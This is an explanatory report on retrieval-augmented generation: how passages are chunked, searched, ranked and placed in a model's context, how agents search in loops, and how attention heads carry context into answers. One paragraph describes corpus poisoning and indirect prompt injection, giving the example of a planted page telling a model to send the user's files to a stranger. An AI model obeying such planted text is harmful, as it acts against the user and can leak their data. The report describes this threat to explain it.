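# Retrieval, long contexts and the influence of retrieved text on a language model's output

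## The two sources a language model answers from

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, which sets the values of billions of internal numbers called weights or parameters. The weights then stay fixed until the developers train the model again. An answer draws on both what the weights encode and the text supplied with the question, which may include an operator's instructions, an attached contract, or a web page that a search engine has just returned. The two sources often agree. When they differ, the answer depends on which one the model follows, and anyone who can add to the supplied text has some influence on the answer.

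### Tokens and the context window

Before a model processes text, a separate step splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. *Models overview*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 150,000 words, so a token averages roughly three quarters of an English word.

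The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can use when it produces an answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory", separate from the training data. Everything in a request counts towards it: the standing instructions of whoever runs the application (the system prompt), every message so far, attached documents, descriptions of the tools the model can use, and the results those tools return. The answer counts too, because the model writes it one token at a time and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and older ones have 200,000. At the ratio above, a million tokens is about 750,000 words, or several long novels.

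The contents of the context window do not carry over to a new conversation unless the application puts them back in.

### A question whose answer changed

The question "Who is the president of Peru?" separates the two sources well because Peru has changed presidents so often. According to Deutsche Welle's *Ninth Election In 10 Years*, Dina Boluarte governed from December 2022 to October 2025 and José Jerí from then until February 2026, when José María Balcázar replaced him. OPB's *José María Balcázar becomes Peru’s eighth president in a decade* (2026) reported that Balcázar would govern for only five months, until the winner of the coming elections took over. Keiko Fujimori took office on July 28, 2026 (Salido and Ruffino, *Keiko Fujimori takes office as Peru's president*, 2026).

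Anthropic publishes a knowledge cutoff for each of its models, which is the date the model's training text ends. The following matches those dates with the list of presidents.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | President of Peru at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | Dina Boluarte |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | José Jerí |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | José María Balcázar |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | José María Balcázar |

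The last column is inferred from dates, not from the models' actual answers. A model could well do worse than its cutoff suggests, because the training text probably contains far more about Boluarte, who held the office for nearly three years, than about Jerí, who held it for about four months. Anthropic has published two dates per model for this sort of reason, one up to which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" and a later one for the training data as a whole. In one edition of its table, the two dates are five months apart for two of the three models.

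No row contains Fujimori. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 date for all four current models, so their training text may include news of the June runoff but cannot include the inauguration. But if an application puts a news report of July 28 into the context window, any of these models, including the oldest, can give the right name.

A model's parametric knowledge, also called its memory, is what it can state from its trained weights alone. Contextual knowledge is the information in the text in its context window. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on contradictions between the two, uses both terms this way and counts user prompts, earlier dialogue and retrieved documents as contextual. The difference matters in practice because contextual knowledge is much easier to change. An operator can replace a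 document in seconds, but the weights contain no entry for Peru, for example, that an editor could look up and correct.

### Why developers supply outside text

The cutoff is the most obvious reason. Retraining a large model every time someone new takes office would cost far too much, and even a model released this week was trained on data collected up to some months ago.

A second reason is that private documents, such as a company's contracts or a hospital's internal protocols, were never in the public training data, and a later cutoff will not add them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in their review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, give the examples of a client's files and a product catalogue. The alternative is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on the new material. Tang and colleagues object that fine-tuning requires access to the weights, which makers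 of closed models do not provide, that its cost grows with the amount of data, and that it degrades the model's existing abilities.

Readers also want to check answers. A model that answers from memory cannot point to the passage that supports its claim, even when the claim is right. If the model answers from a retrieved document, the application can show the page to the reader, who can judge whether it supports the answer and whether it is trustworthy.

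### From one search per question to agents

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching passages from an outside collection and placing them in the context window before the model answers. A passage is a piece of a document, usually a few hundred tokens long, that the system stores, retrieves and inserts as a unit. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and joined a search component to BART, a text-generating model whose 400 million parameters make it very small by present standards.

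For each question the system fetched a handful of passages, often five or ten. The generator then read the question together with each passage separately, and the system combined the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y a possible answer and z a passage, and the sum runs over the passages that the search ranks highest. The first factor is the weight the search component gives each passage. The second is the probability that the generator produces y given the question and that passage. Suppose one passage has a weight of 0.7 and leads to the answer "Fujimori" with probability 0.9, and another has a weight of 0.3 and leads to it with probability 0.1. The probability of that answer is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A second version of the system repeated this mixing for every token, so different passages could supply different parts of a sentence.

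On a standard set of questions from Google users, the system gave the exact answer 44.5 percent of the time, against 36.6 percent for the best model that answered from memory alone. A smaller experiment tested the influence of retrieved text more directly. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, such as the president of Peru. They changed only the copy of Wikipedia it searched, not its weights. With the 2016 copy, the system named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy it named 68 percent of the 2018 leaders. With the copy from the wrong year, accuracy fell to 12 percent for the 2016 leaders and 4 percent for the 2018 leaders.

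The experiment shows that an operator can update a system's answers without retraining it, and that an out-of-date collection produces out-of-date answers. The figures may not apply as well to a 2026 model, because Lewis and colleagues trained their small generator specifically to answer from passages, and a large general-purpose model has learned much more that could conflict with those passages.

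Even that early system still used its memory. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, it gave the right one in 11.8 percent of cases. In another test, it used both sources to write a quiz clue about Hemingway that named two of his novels. A particular passage had a large weight as each title began, but after the title's first token the weights of the passages evened out. The generator could complete the titles without any passage.

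The original design ran one search per question, so it could not recover from a badly chosen query. Later systems searched several times on a schedule the designer had fixed. Since then, control has moved to the model. Tang and colleagues distinguish pipelines, in which the designer decides in advance when to search, from agentic systems, in which the model decides as it works whether to search, for what, and when to stop. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as search, email or code execution. Asked whether Peru's president has a majority in Congress, an agent might search for the president's name, then for her party's seats, then search again because the first two results disagree. Some developers now train this behaviour directly. Search-R1, one of the systems in the review, learned to alternate reasoning and searching by reinforcement learning, that is, from rewards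 for good results.

Tang and colleagues note that a fixed workflow may still be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions. What an agent retrieves also matters more, because each result enters the context window and can shape the next query. One misleading page early in the work may steer everything after it, and the user typically sees little of this material. An agent with access to email can also take action because of a page it has read, whereas a plain question-answering system could only give a wrong answer.

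### What the model receives

Present systems mostly do without the 2020 formula. The default, according to Tang and colleagues, is to join the question and all the passages into one prompt, which works with any model that accepts a prompt of that length. A short example, with invented wording, might contain these parts:

| Part | Where it comes from | Text |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The company that runs the application | Answer from the passages below and name the passage you used. |
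| Passage 1 | An encyclopedia page saved in 2024 | Dina Boluarte is the president of Peru. |
| Passage 2 | A news report of July 28, 2026 | Keiko Fujimori took office today as president of Peru. |
| Question | The user | Who is the president of Peru? |

The model receives the parts shown in the table as one continuous sequence of perhaps sixty tokens. It gets the contents of the middle column only if the application writes them into the text. Otherwise, nothing in the sequence shows that Passage 1 is two years old. Providers insert special markers between the parts and train their models to give the system instructions more authority than a document. But the markers are also tokens, and the model's ability to separate an instruction from a quoted page depends largely on what it has learned about them. In the 2020 design, the generator never processed two passages together. Now all the passages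 and the operator's instructions share one sequence, and any of them can affect how the model treats the rest.

### Conflicts, faithfulness and planted text

If Claude Opus 4.5 receives this prompt and its memory holds Boluarte as president, Passage 2 contradicts that memory, which is a context-memory conflict. Passage 2 also contradicts Passage 1, and a contradiction between passages in the same context window is an inter-context conflict. Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts to two main causes, outdated training data and misinformation in the text that the model reads. The model should follow the passage if its training data is outdated, but keep to its memory if the passage is misinformation. The contradiction alone does not reveal which case applies. Memory is also an uncertain standard for judging a passage, because a model can give different answers to the same question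 when it is worded differently.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer states only what the supplied text supports. If the search had returned only Passage 1, the answer "Boluarte" would be faithful, but it has been false since October 2025. The answer "Fujimori" would be true but unfaithful, because nothing in the supplied text supports it. A system can therefore cite its sources accurately and still mislead, and Lewis and colleagues warned that probably no outside source will ever be entirely factual. Tang and colleagues point out that an evaluation that scores only the final answer cannot distinguish a system that failed to find the evidence from one that found it but did not use it.

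The faulty text so far has been merely old, but someone may also plant it deliberately. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds a page with false information, such as the wrong winner of the election, to a collection so that the system retrieves it and gives a wrong answer. A page can also contain an instruction to the model, such as to send the user's files to a stranger. If the model follows it against the user's wishes, this is called indirect prompt injection. Fact-checking would catch the wrong election result but not the instruction, which is neither true nor false and can appear in a page whose factual statements are all correct. Whether the injection succeeds depends on whether the model treats a stranger's text as a command.

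The rest of this report follows the path of a document, starting with its selection and placement. It then covers attention, the operation through which text in the context window reaches the answer, and the difficulty of finding one relevant passage in a very long context. The next topics are contradictions between a passage and the model's memory, contradictions among passages, and whether an answer, its citations and the cited text agree. Ordinary retrieved text can make a model less safe without anyone intending it, and the report covers this problem before deliberate attacks: planting false documents in a collection, extracting private ones from it, and hiding instructions in a page. It then covers defences and their costs, and ends with an assessment of the evidence as a whole.

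## How documents are selected and placed in the context window

Before a retrieved document can affect an answer, software has to cut it into passages, find the relevant ones and write them into the prompt. A mistake at any step limits the later steps, because the model cannot use a passage it never receives. One example is the question "When did Peru's current president take office?", asked of a collection of news reports about Fujimori and her three predecessors. The right answer is July 28, 2026.

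### Splitting and indexing

The simplest method cuts each document every few hundred tokens, usually with some overlap between neighbouring passages. It is fast but ignores meaning. Suppose a report contains the sentences "Keiko Fujimori won the June runoff. Her term began on July 28, 2026." If a cut falls between them, the second passage contains the date but not the name, and a search for Fujimori may miss it. Tang and colleagues describe two remedies in their review. In late chunking, a program processes the whole document before computing a representation of each passage, so the representation of the passage beginning "Her term" still reflects whose term it was. In adaptive chunking, a language model or a signal that takes less computation determines where to cut. Either remedy usually requires an extra pass over the collection.

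The system then builds an index, a data structure for finding passages without reading them all. Some systems also store questions that each passage might answer, so that a user's question can be compared with other questions rather than with statements. All this happens before users ask anything, so the designer has to guess which way of splitting the documents will suit their questions.

### Matching words and matching meaning

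BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, give it in this form, here with the constant k written as k₁:

score(x, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) ]

The sum runs over the words t that occur in both the query x and the passage d. Here f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in the passage, |d| is the passage's length, and L is the average passage length. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words, so "Peru" counts for more than "when". The constant k₁ limits the effect of repetition. If k₁ is 1.2 and the passage has average length, the factor after IDF is 1 for one occurrence, about 1.4 for two, and never more than 2.2. The constant b sets how much a long passage's score is reduced for its length.

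Suppose the index contains the passage "Keiko Fujimori won the June runoff, and her term began on July 28, 2026." It has no words in common with the question, so its BM25 score is zero. "José Jerí took office as president of Peru in October 2025" shares "office", "president" and "Peru" with the question, so it scores well. It is a hard distractor, a passage that resembles the question but does not support the right answer. Similar reports about Balcázar and Boluarte are also hard distractors.

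Embedding search was designed for this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text. One trained network, the encoder, turns every passage into a vector, and another turns the question into a vector of the same length. Training pulls questions towards the passages that answer them, so "take office" and "term began" can end up close together. The usual measure of similarity multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the system keeps the k passages with the highest scores:

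s(x, d) = q · d = Σ qᵢdᵢ

top-k(x) = the k passages d with the largest s(x, d)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. In this example, the question is (0.8, 0.6), the Fujimori passage is (0.6, 0.8), the Jerí passage is (0.96, 0.28) and a visitor's guide to Lima is (0, 1). The passages score 0.96, 0.94 and 0.60 respectively, so the Fujimori passage, which contains the evidence, now ranks narrowly first.

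The method is fast because the system computes the passage vectors once and needs only one new vector per question. Lewis and colleagues trained only the question encoder and the generator, because each update to the passage encoder would have meant encoding the collection again. But the encoders process the question and passage separately, so the passage's vector may lack a detail that matters for a particular question.

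Word matching remains useful for product codes, proper names and program code, where the exact string matters. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which plain BM25 outperformed three popular embedding models.

### Combining the lists and reranking

Many systems run both searches and merge the results, which is called hybrid search. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common merging method, gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list that contains it. Suppose the embedding search ranks the passages Fujimori, Jerí, Balcázar, Boluarte, and BM25 returns Jerí, Balcázar, Boluarte. Jerí then gets 1/62 + 1/61, or about 0.033, while Fujimori gets only 1/61, or about 0.016, and drops to fourth place. Tang and colleagues call hybrid search a robust default because the two searches tend to fail on different queries. But merging can also demote a passage that only one search found, even if that search ranked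 it first.

A reranker can correct this. It is a slower model that reads the question together with the candidate passages, so it can use details that are lost when each is encoded as a separate vector. Some rerankers score passages one at a time, and others compare them in pairs or as a list. One that reads the whole list could identify July 2026 as the latest date and move the Fujimori passage up. Reading every passage in a large collection this way would take too much computation, so rerankers work only on the few dozen or few hundred candidates from the first search and cannot recover evidence that the search missed.

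### How many passages to keep

In the merged list, the top three passages are hard distractors and the evidence ranks fourth, so k must be at least 4 to include it. If the reranker moves the evidence to second place, k = 2 is enough. The designer has to fix k (or a rule for choosing it) without knowing where the evidence will rank. The following invented figures describe 100 questions of this kind, each with one evidence passage. Each passage is 300 tokens long.

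| k | Questions whose evidence is included | Hard distractors per question, on average | Tokens added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.5 | 300 |
| 5 | 80 | 2.5 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 93 | 8 | 6,000 |
| 50 | 96 | 15 | 15,000 |

Raising k, the number of retrieved documents, from 5 to 20 retrieves the evidence for 13 more questions. It also adds five or six hard distractors to the average prompt, including the prompts for the 80 questions that already had their evidence. Hard distractors can lower accuracy even when the evidence is present, so the best k is often smaller than the number of documents that would fit in the context window.

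### From a weighted sum to a single prompt

In the 2020 design, the probability of an answer was a weighted sum over the top k passages, and the similarity scores set the weight of each passage z:

p(z | x) = exp(s(x, z)) / Σ exp(s(x, z′))

The sum runs over the same k passages, so the weights add up to one. With only the Fujimori and Jerí passages, at 0.96 and 0.94, the weights are about 0.51 and 0.49. If the generator copies the date from whichever passage it is given, the system gives the two dates almost equal probability. The generator processes each passage separately, so it never compares July 2026 with October 2025.

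Most present systems join the passages into one text instead. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write this as c = Concat(d₁, …, dₖ), after which the model generates its answer from p(y | c, x). The model can then compare the dates, or combine a name from one passage with a date from another. However, the search scores no longer limit each passage's influence. A passage with a weight of 0.05 could add at most 0.05 to the probability of an answer in the weighted sum, but even the lowest-ranked passage can determine the whole answer in a joined prompt. Joining more passages also takes more computation, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length. To avoid this, Tang, Ni and colleagues tested a method that converts each document into a small set of extra weights. Used alone,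 it did not consistently beat putting the text in the prompt, but the two together gave the best results.

### The limits of one vector per passage

Some combinations of passages are impossible to retrieve with a single vector each, however good the training. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a collection of n passages in which every possible set of k passages is the right result for some query. For each set there must be a query vector that scores its members above everything else, by a gap of at least 2γ. With vectors of length one and d numbers each, they proved that

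C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k passages. The proof is short. If two queries must return different sets, their vectors have to lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes limits how many there can be.

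With γ at 0.1 and a million passages, each vector needs at least 12 numbers to make every pair of passages retrievable, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. For sets of 1,000 from a billion passages, the minimum is 6,177, more than the roughly 4,096 numbers in the largest embeddings used in research. Weller and colleagues think real models need far more than these minimums.

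Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of what different people like and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?" Each query has two right answers, and together the queries cover nearly every pair among 46 of the people. The best embedding models struggled to find even 20 percent of the right descriptions in their top 100 results. BM25 was almost perfect, but its score fell by more than 89 percent when the liked items were replaced with synonyms in a smaller version of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it was given only the 46 relevant descriptions to rerank.

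LIMIT does not show that the proven bound causes these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 numbers per vector are enough for the 46 descriptions when the vectors are optimised directly on the test answers, yet real models with thousands of numbers per vector still failed. Later work also suggests that the bound may not be the cause. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that a dimension proportional to k · log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for the widest possible gap. Because n appears only inside the logarithm, going from a million passages to a billion multiplies the required dimension by about 1.6 when k is 10.

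*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured how close real query encoders come to the best retrieval that a fixed set of passage vectors allows. For each query in 20 datasets, the researchers calculated a query vector that would retrieve as many of the right documents as possible. On nearly every dataset, these vectors could find at least 95 percent of the right documents. Trained query encoders rarely found more than 50 percent and often found less than 25 percent. They fell short of the calculated vectors even when they could return 100 documents. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions share few words with their answers, a fine-tuned encoder found 98 percent of the right documents for its training queries but only 25 percent for new ones.

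The ceiling is optimistic because Wikum and colleagues computed it using the correct answers, which no working system has. Even so, it suggests that when a question has one or two evidence passages, retrieval is more likely to fail because the query vector is badly placed than because it has too few dimensions. The theorem matters more for queries that combine conditions freely, such as "novels from 1849 or novels by George Sand", because they can pick out almost any set of documents.

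One alternative is to store a vector for every token. A passage's score is then found by taking the best match in the passage for each of the question's tokens and adding up the match scores. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs a family of queries and documents for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large, while several vectors of moderate size are enough. On LIMIT, Wikum and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model of this type retrieved 99.8 percent of the right documents for new queries, against 6.8 percent for a fine-tuned single-vector model. Storing a vector for every token makes the index much larger.

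### Search as a loop

An agent can make up for a poor first search by writing a better query. For the Peru question it might first look up who the president is, and then search for "Fujimori term began". This second query shares words with the evidence passage, which the original question did not. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the process as a loop around a working memory M, which initially holds only the user's question. At each step t the model chooses an action on the basis of M: write a query, reason, use another tool or stop. If it searches, the result oₜ joins the memory, so that

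Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}

When the model chooses to stop, it answers from whatever the memory contains. In practice the memory is mostly the context window.

The agent usually has two tools. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), one searches and returns a ranked list of snippets with document numbers and relevance scores, and the other fetches a document's full text by its number. Because snippets omit parts of the document, the instructions in *ACM* (2026) require the agent to read at least one full page before it answers.

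Full pages soon fill the window, and developers have tried several ways to make room:

- *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the model of that name, describes replacing all but the latest search results with a note that the text has been left out.
- *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), about a medical search agent, clears the whole record of tool calls once it passes a set length. The agent starts again with the question and a minimal description of the task.
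- *RECAP* (2026) carries forward the original task, a summary of the work so far and the last few rounds in full.
- In *ACM*, the agent decides when to summarise, and it can later pull details from the original messages behind a summary.

Clearing the whole context works surprisingly well. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of web questions that combine many conditions, it raised the QuarkMedSearch agent's score by 10.6 points in English and 9.6 in Chinese. *GLM-5* combines clearing with replacing old results and reports a score of 75.9 on the same benchmark. *AgentSwing* (2026) offers an explanation. An agent that never clears its context follows a single line of search and fails if it runs out of room before answering. Resets give it several attempts, each with a shorter context, and answers from shorter contexts are more often right. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra attempts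 rather than the shorter context. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), clearing earlier left fewer searches inconclusive but used more tool calls and left more runs unfinished.

Summarizing poses a different risk, because the model answers from its own summary of a page after the page has been removed from the context. If the summary attributes Jerí's date to Fujimori, nothing in the context reveals the mistake. *ACM* lets the agent check the original messages, but the agent will do so only if something prompts it to.

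### Retrieving passages or loading everything

With a window of a million tokens, an operator can often skip the search and load whole documents. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 162 expert-checked safety questions about three factory machines. Two small OpenAI models answered 73.1 percent correctly with the manuals for all three machines in the prompt, against 65.4 percent with passages from an embedding search. Word matching did worse than either. Loading everything cost 26 times as much per question. The smaller model with all the manuals also beat the larger one with retrieved passages, 70.4 percent to 67.3, so in this case adding more text helped more than using a larger model. Another model graded the answers, and Hamilton and colleagues limited the collection to what would fit in the window, while most companies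 have far more text than three manuals.

Retrieval does badly when the answer is spread across a document. In *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026), ordinary RAG correctly answered 35.4 percent of 295 questions about ten screenplays. DocETL, the most accurate system in the comparison, reached 57.3 percent but used about 41,000 tokens per question. The index proposed in the paper reached 55.9 percent with about 4,000 tokens per question, plus a one-time 2.1 million tokens to build it. After about 57 questions, it has used fewer tokens in total than DocETL, so it suits a collection that people consult often and that seldom changes.

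On long illustrated documents, an agent can score higher than either a single search or a model given every page. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026), an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 62.5 percent with about 20,000 input tokens per question. Giving the model every page as an image took 30,000 tokens and scored 58.8 percent. A single search used fewer tokens than either and scored about 6 points below the agent. When the raw PDF file was sent, accuracy was 42.6 points lower at 125 to 150 pages than at 50 to 75, mostly because requests that exceeded the provider's size limit scored zero. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how well models read long texts.

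Differences of this kind help explain why *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) finds contradictory conclusions in the literature. Results depend on the collection, the questions and the quality of the search, and *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) adds that retrieval is sensitive to the size and number of passages. Loading everything works better when the material fits in the window, missing a passage would be a serious problem and there are few questions to answer. Retrieval works better for large collections and for questions that one or two passages can settle. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes systems that combine the two by deciding for each query whether the retrieved passages are enough and reading the full source only if they are not.

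### What to store in the weights

Developers face a similar choice before a model is released, since they can train on a given text, keep it in a searchable collection, or do both. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and gave them searchable collections of different sizes drawn from the same source. They tested the models on nine sets of questions, with five retrieved passages each, and fitted this formula to the results:

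L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · (D/(10N))^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

L is the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the searchable collection. P is the loss without retrieval, so everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval. C, δ, ζ and η are constants fitted to each set of questions. Positive values of δ and ζ mean that retrieval helps more when the model is smaller and has had less training for its size. Both were positive on seven of the nine question sets.

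The collections held up to twenty tokens per parameter, but in the median case one token per parameter gave 91 percent of the largest improvement observed. A model often benefits from seeing a fact again even when it has already trained on the page that states it. For models with at least 728 million parameters, searching their own training data preserved 72 to 92 percent of the gain from searching unseen text.

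Which models benefit most from retrieval depends on the measure. Retrieval raised the probability of the right answer most for small, lightly trained models. On multiple-choice questions, where the right answer has to be more probable than the alternatives, it raised accuracy most for large, well-trained models. A developer who looked only at the loss could wrongly conclude that larger models benefit little from retrieval.

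This evidence doesn't establish which kinds of knowledge belong in the weights and which belong in a collection. Singh and colleagues mention keeping reasoning in the weights and leaving facts to retrieval, but only as future work. In one of their additional tests, wording queries more like the answers improved results on knowledge-heavy tasks and changed little elsewhere, which is consistent with that division. Their collections were random samples of web text, so the figure of one token per parameter can't be used to decide how many contracts or manuals a company should index. They also used only one search method, and their largest model, at 3 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

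## How text in the context reaches the answer

A passage in the prompt can affect the answer only if the network carries information from it to the position where it predicts the next token. Attention carries this information, and researchers study it in two ways. They can record what happens inside a model while it answers, but this evidence is correlational, because the answer may not have depended on a component that was active when it appeared. They can also intervene by switching a component off or altering its output to see whether the answer changes. Both methods need access to a model's internals, so this research uses open models, mostly with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

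### Queries, keys and values

A transformer, the type of network used in these studies, represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it received. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities.

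An attention block consists of many heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 1,200 across all its layers. Each head has three learned matrices, which turn a token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far to find their weights, and its output is the weighted sum of their values. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, give the standard formula for all tokens at once. For the last token alone it becomes:

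aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √m) / Σ exp(q · kⱼ / √m)

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ

The first line is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The sum runs over all tokens j that the head can use, and m is how many numbers the query contains.

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, m is 4 and the query is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "July", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "Fujimori" and (1, −1, 0, 0) for "the".

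| Token | q · k | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| Fujimori | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

If the first numbers in the three values are 10, 2 and 0, the first number in the output is 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 2 = 7.14, most of which comes from "July". A fourth token with the same key as "July", such as "October" in the report about Jerí, would cut the weight on "July" to 0.40. Long contexts contain many tokens that reduce the weight in this way.

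A token can receive a large attention weight without affecting the answer. Its value vector may contain nothing relevant to the question, or later layers may cancel what the attention head added.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy text from the context into the answer. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. They counted a head as copying a token when the model produced a token from the needle and the head's largest weight was on that same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copied:

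retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set the head copied. A head that copies nine of a needle's ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with contexts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths.

Only 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. The pattern held in four families of open models, mostly with 6 to 34 billion parameters. Models trained further for chat or longer contexts kept largely the same retrieval heads, so these heads probably form during the initial large-scale training.

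This evidence is correlational, because a head can put its weight on the right token while other heads do the copying. Wu and colleagues therefore masked heads, which removes their contribution. When they masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 percent of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. A model with some retrieval heads masked mentioned the sandwich but left out the park, and when all of them were masked, its answer was still fluent but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge.

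They also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on recent news articles, whose contents it could not have memorised. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, a measure of overlap with the right answer, by up to 23.1 percent, while masking other heads had no significant effect. On knowledge and arithmetic benchmarks, masking retrieval heads barely affected performance when the model gave only a final answer, but lowered it substantially when the model reasoned step by step, which requires referring back to the question and earlier steps.

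A fixed ranking of heads by average score hides how much the set of copying heads changes from token to token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, recorded which heads copied each token in five open models of about 3 to 13 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. Lin and colleagues then masked the heads copying the current token and generated the token again. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero as the number of masked heads rose to 20. Other heads, including some from the fixed ranking, began to copy in their place but could not make up for the loss.

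Masking the same number of heads from the fixed ranking did less damage. That comparison is somewhat uneven, since the first set contains only heads already focused on the right token. Lin and colleagues also infer that models plan their retrieval, because the final vector at one step correlates at 0.915 with the pattern of copying heads two steps later. The correlation may have other causes, such as the predictable wording of the needle.

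The choice of test also affects which heads researchers find. *DySCO* (2026) uses heads selected by the attention between a question and its context in realistic tasks, without requiring that they copy anything. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) describes "contextual heads" that influence the model's overall attention. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only five of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

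### How the model recalls a fact from its weights

Recall from memory also depends on attention. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL and another early model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They disabled parts of the network and found that feed-forward blocks in the early layers matter most for the tokens in the prompt, while attention blocks in the middle and late layers matter most for the last token. They propose that the early blocks add associated information to a token's vector, so the vector for "France" comes to contain something about Paris. Attention heads in later layers can then take "Paris" from the vector for "France" and "Rome" from the vector for "Rome".

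In one experiment, researchers blocked attention from the last token to particular words. When GPT-2 XL was answering from memory, blocking "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, while blocking the first "France" made it less probable.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) suggests that a language model recalls an answer by adding up several partial contributions. When the model is asked which sport an athlete plays, some attention heads attend mostly to the athlete's name, others to the words about playing a sport, and others to both. Each contribution supports wrong answers as well as the right one, but their sum is more accurate than any single contribution.

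### Memory heads and context heads

If some heads retrieve the remembered answer and others copy the one in the context, changing a few heads might control which answer appears. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tried this with false statements about capitals, such as the claim that London is the capital of Poland. They calculated how much each head in Pythia-1.4b added to the logits of "London" and "Warsaw". This correlational step identified memory heads, which favoured the remembered city, and in-context heads, which favoured the city in the prompt.

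Multiplying the values of a single memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the context from 26 to 86 percent over 62,992 prompts, and lowered the share of remembered answers from 43 to 4 percent. Strengthening the same head had a smaller effect, raising the share of remembered answers only to 50 percent.

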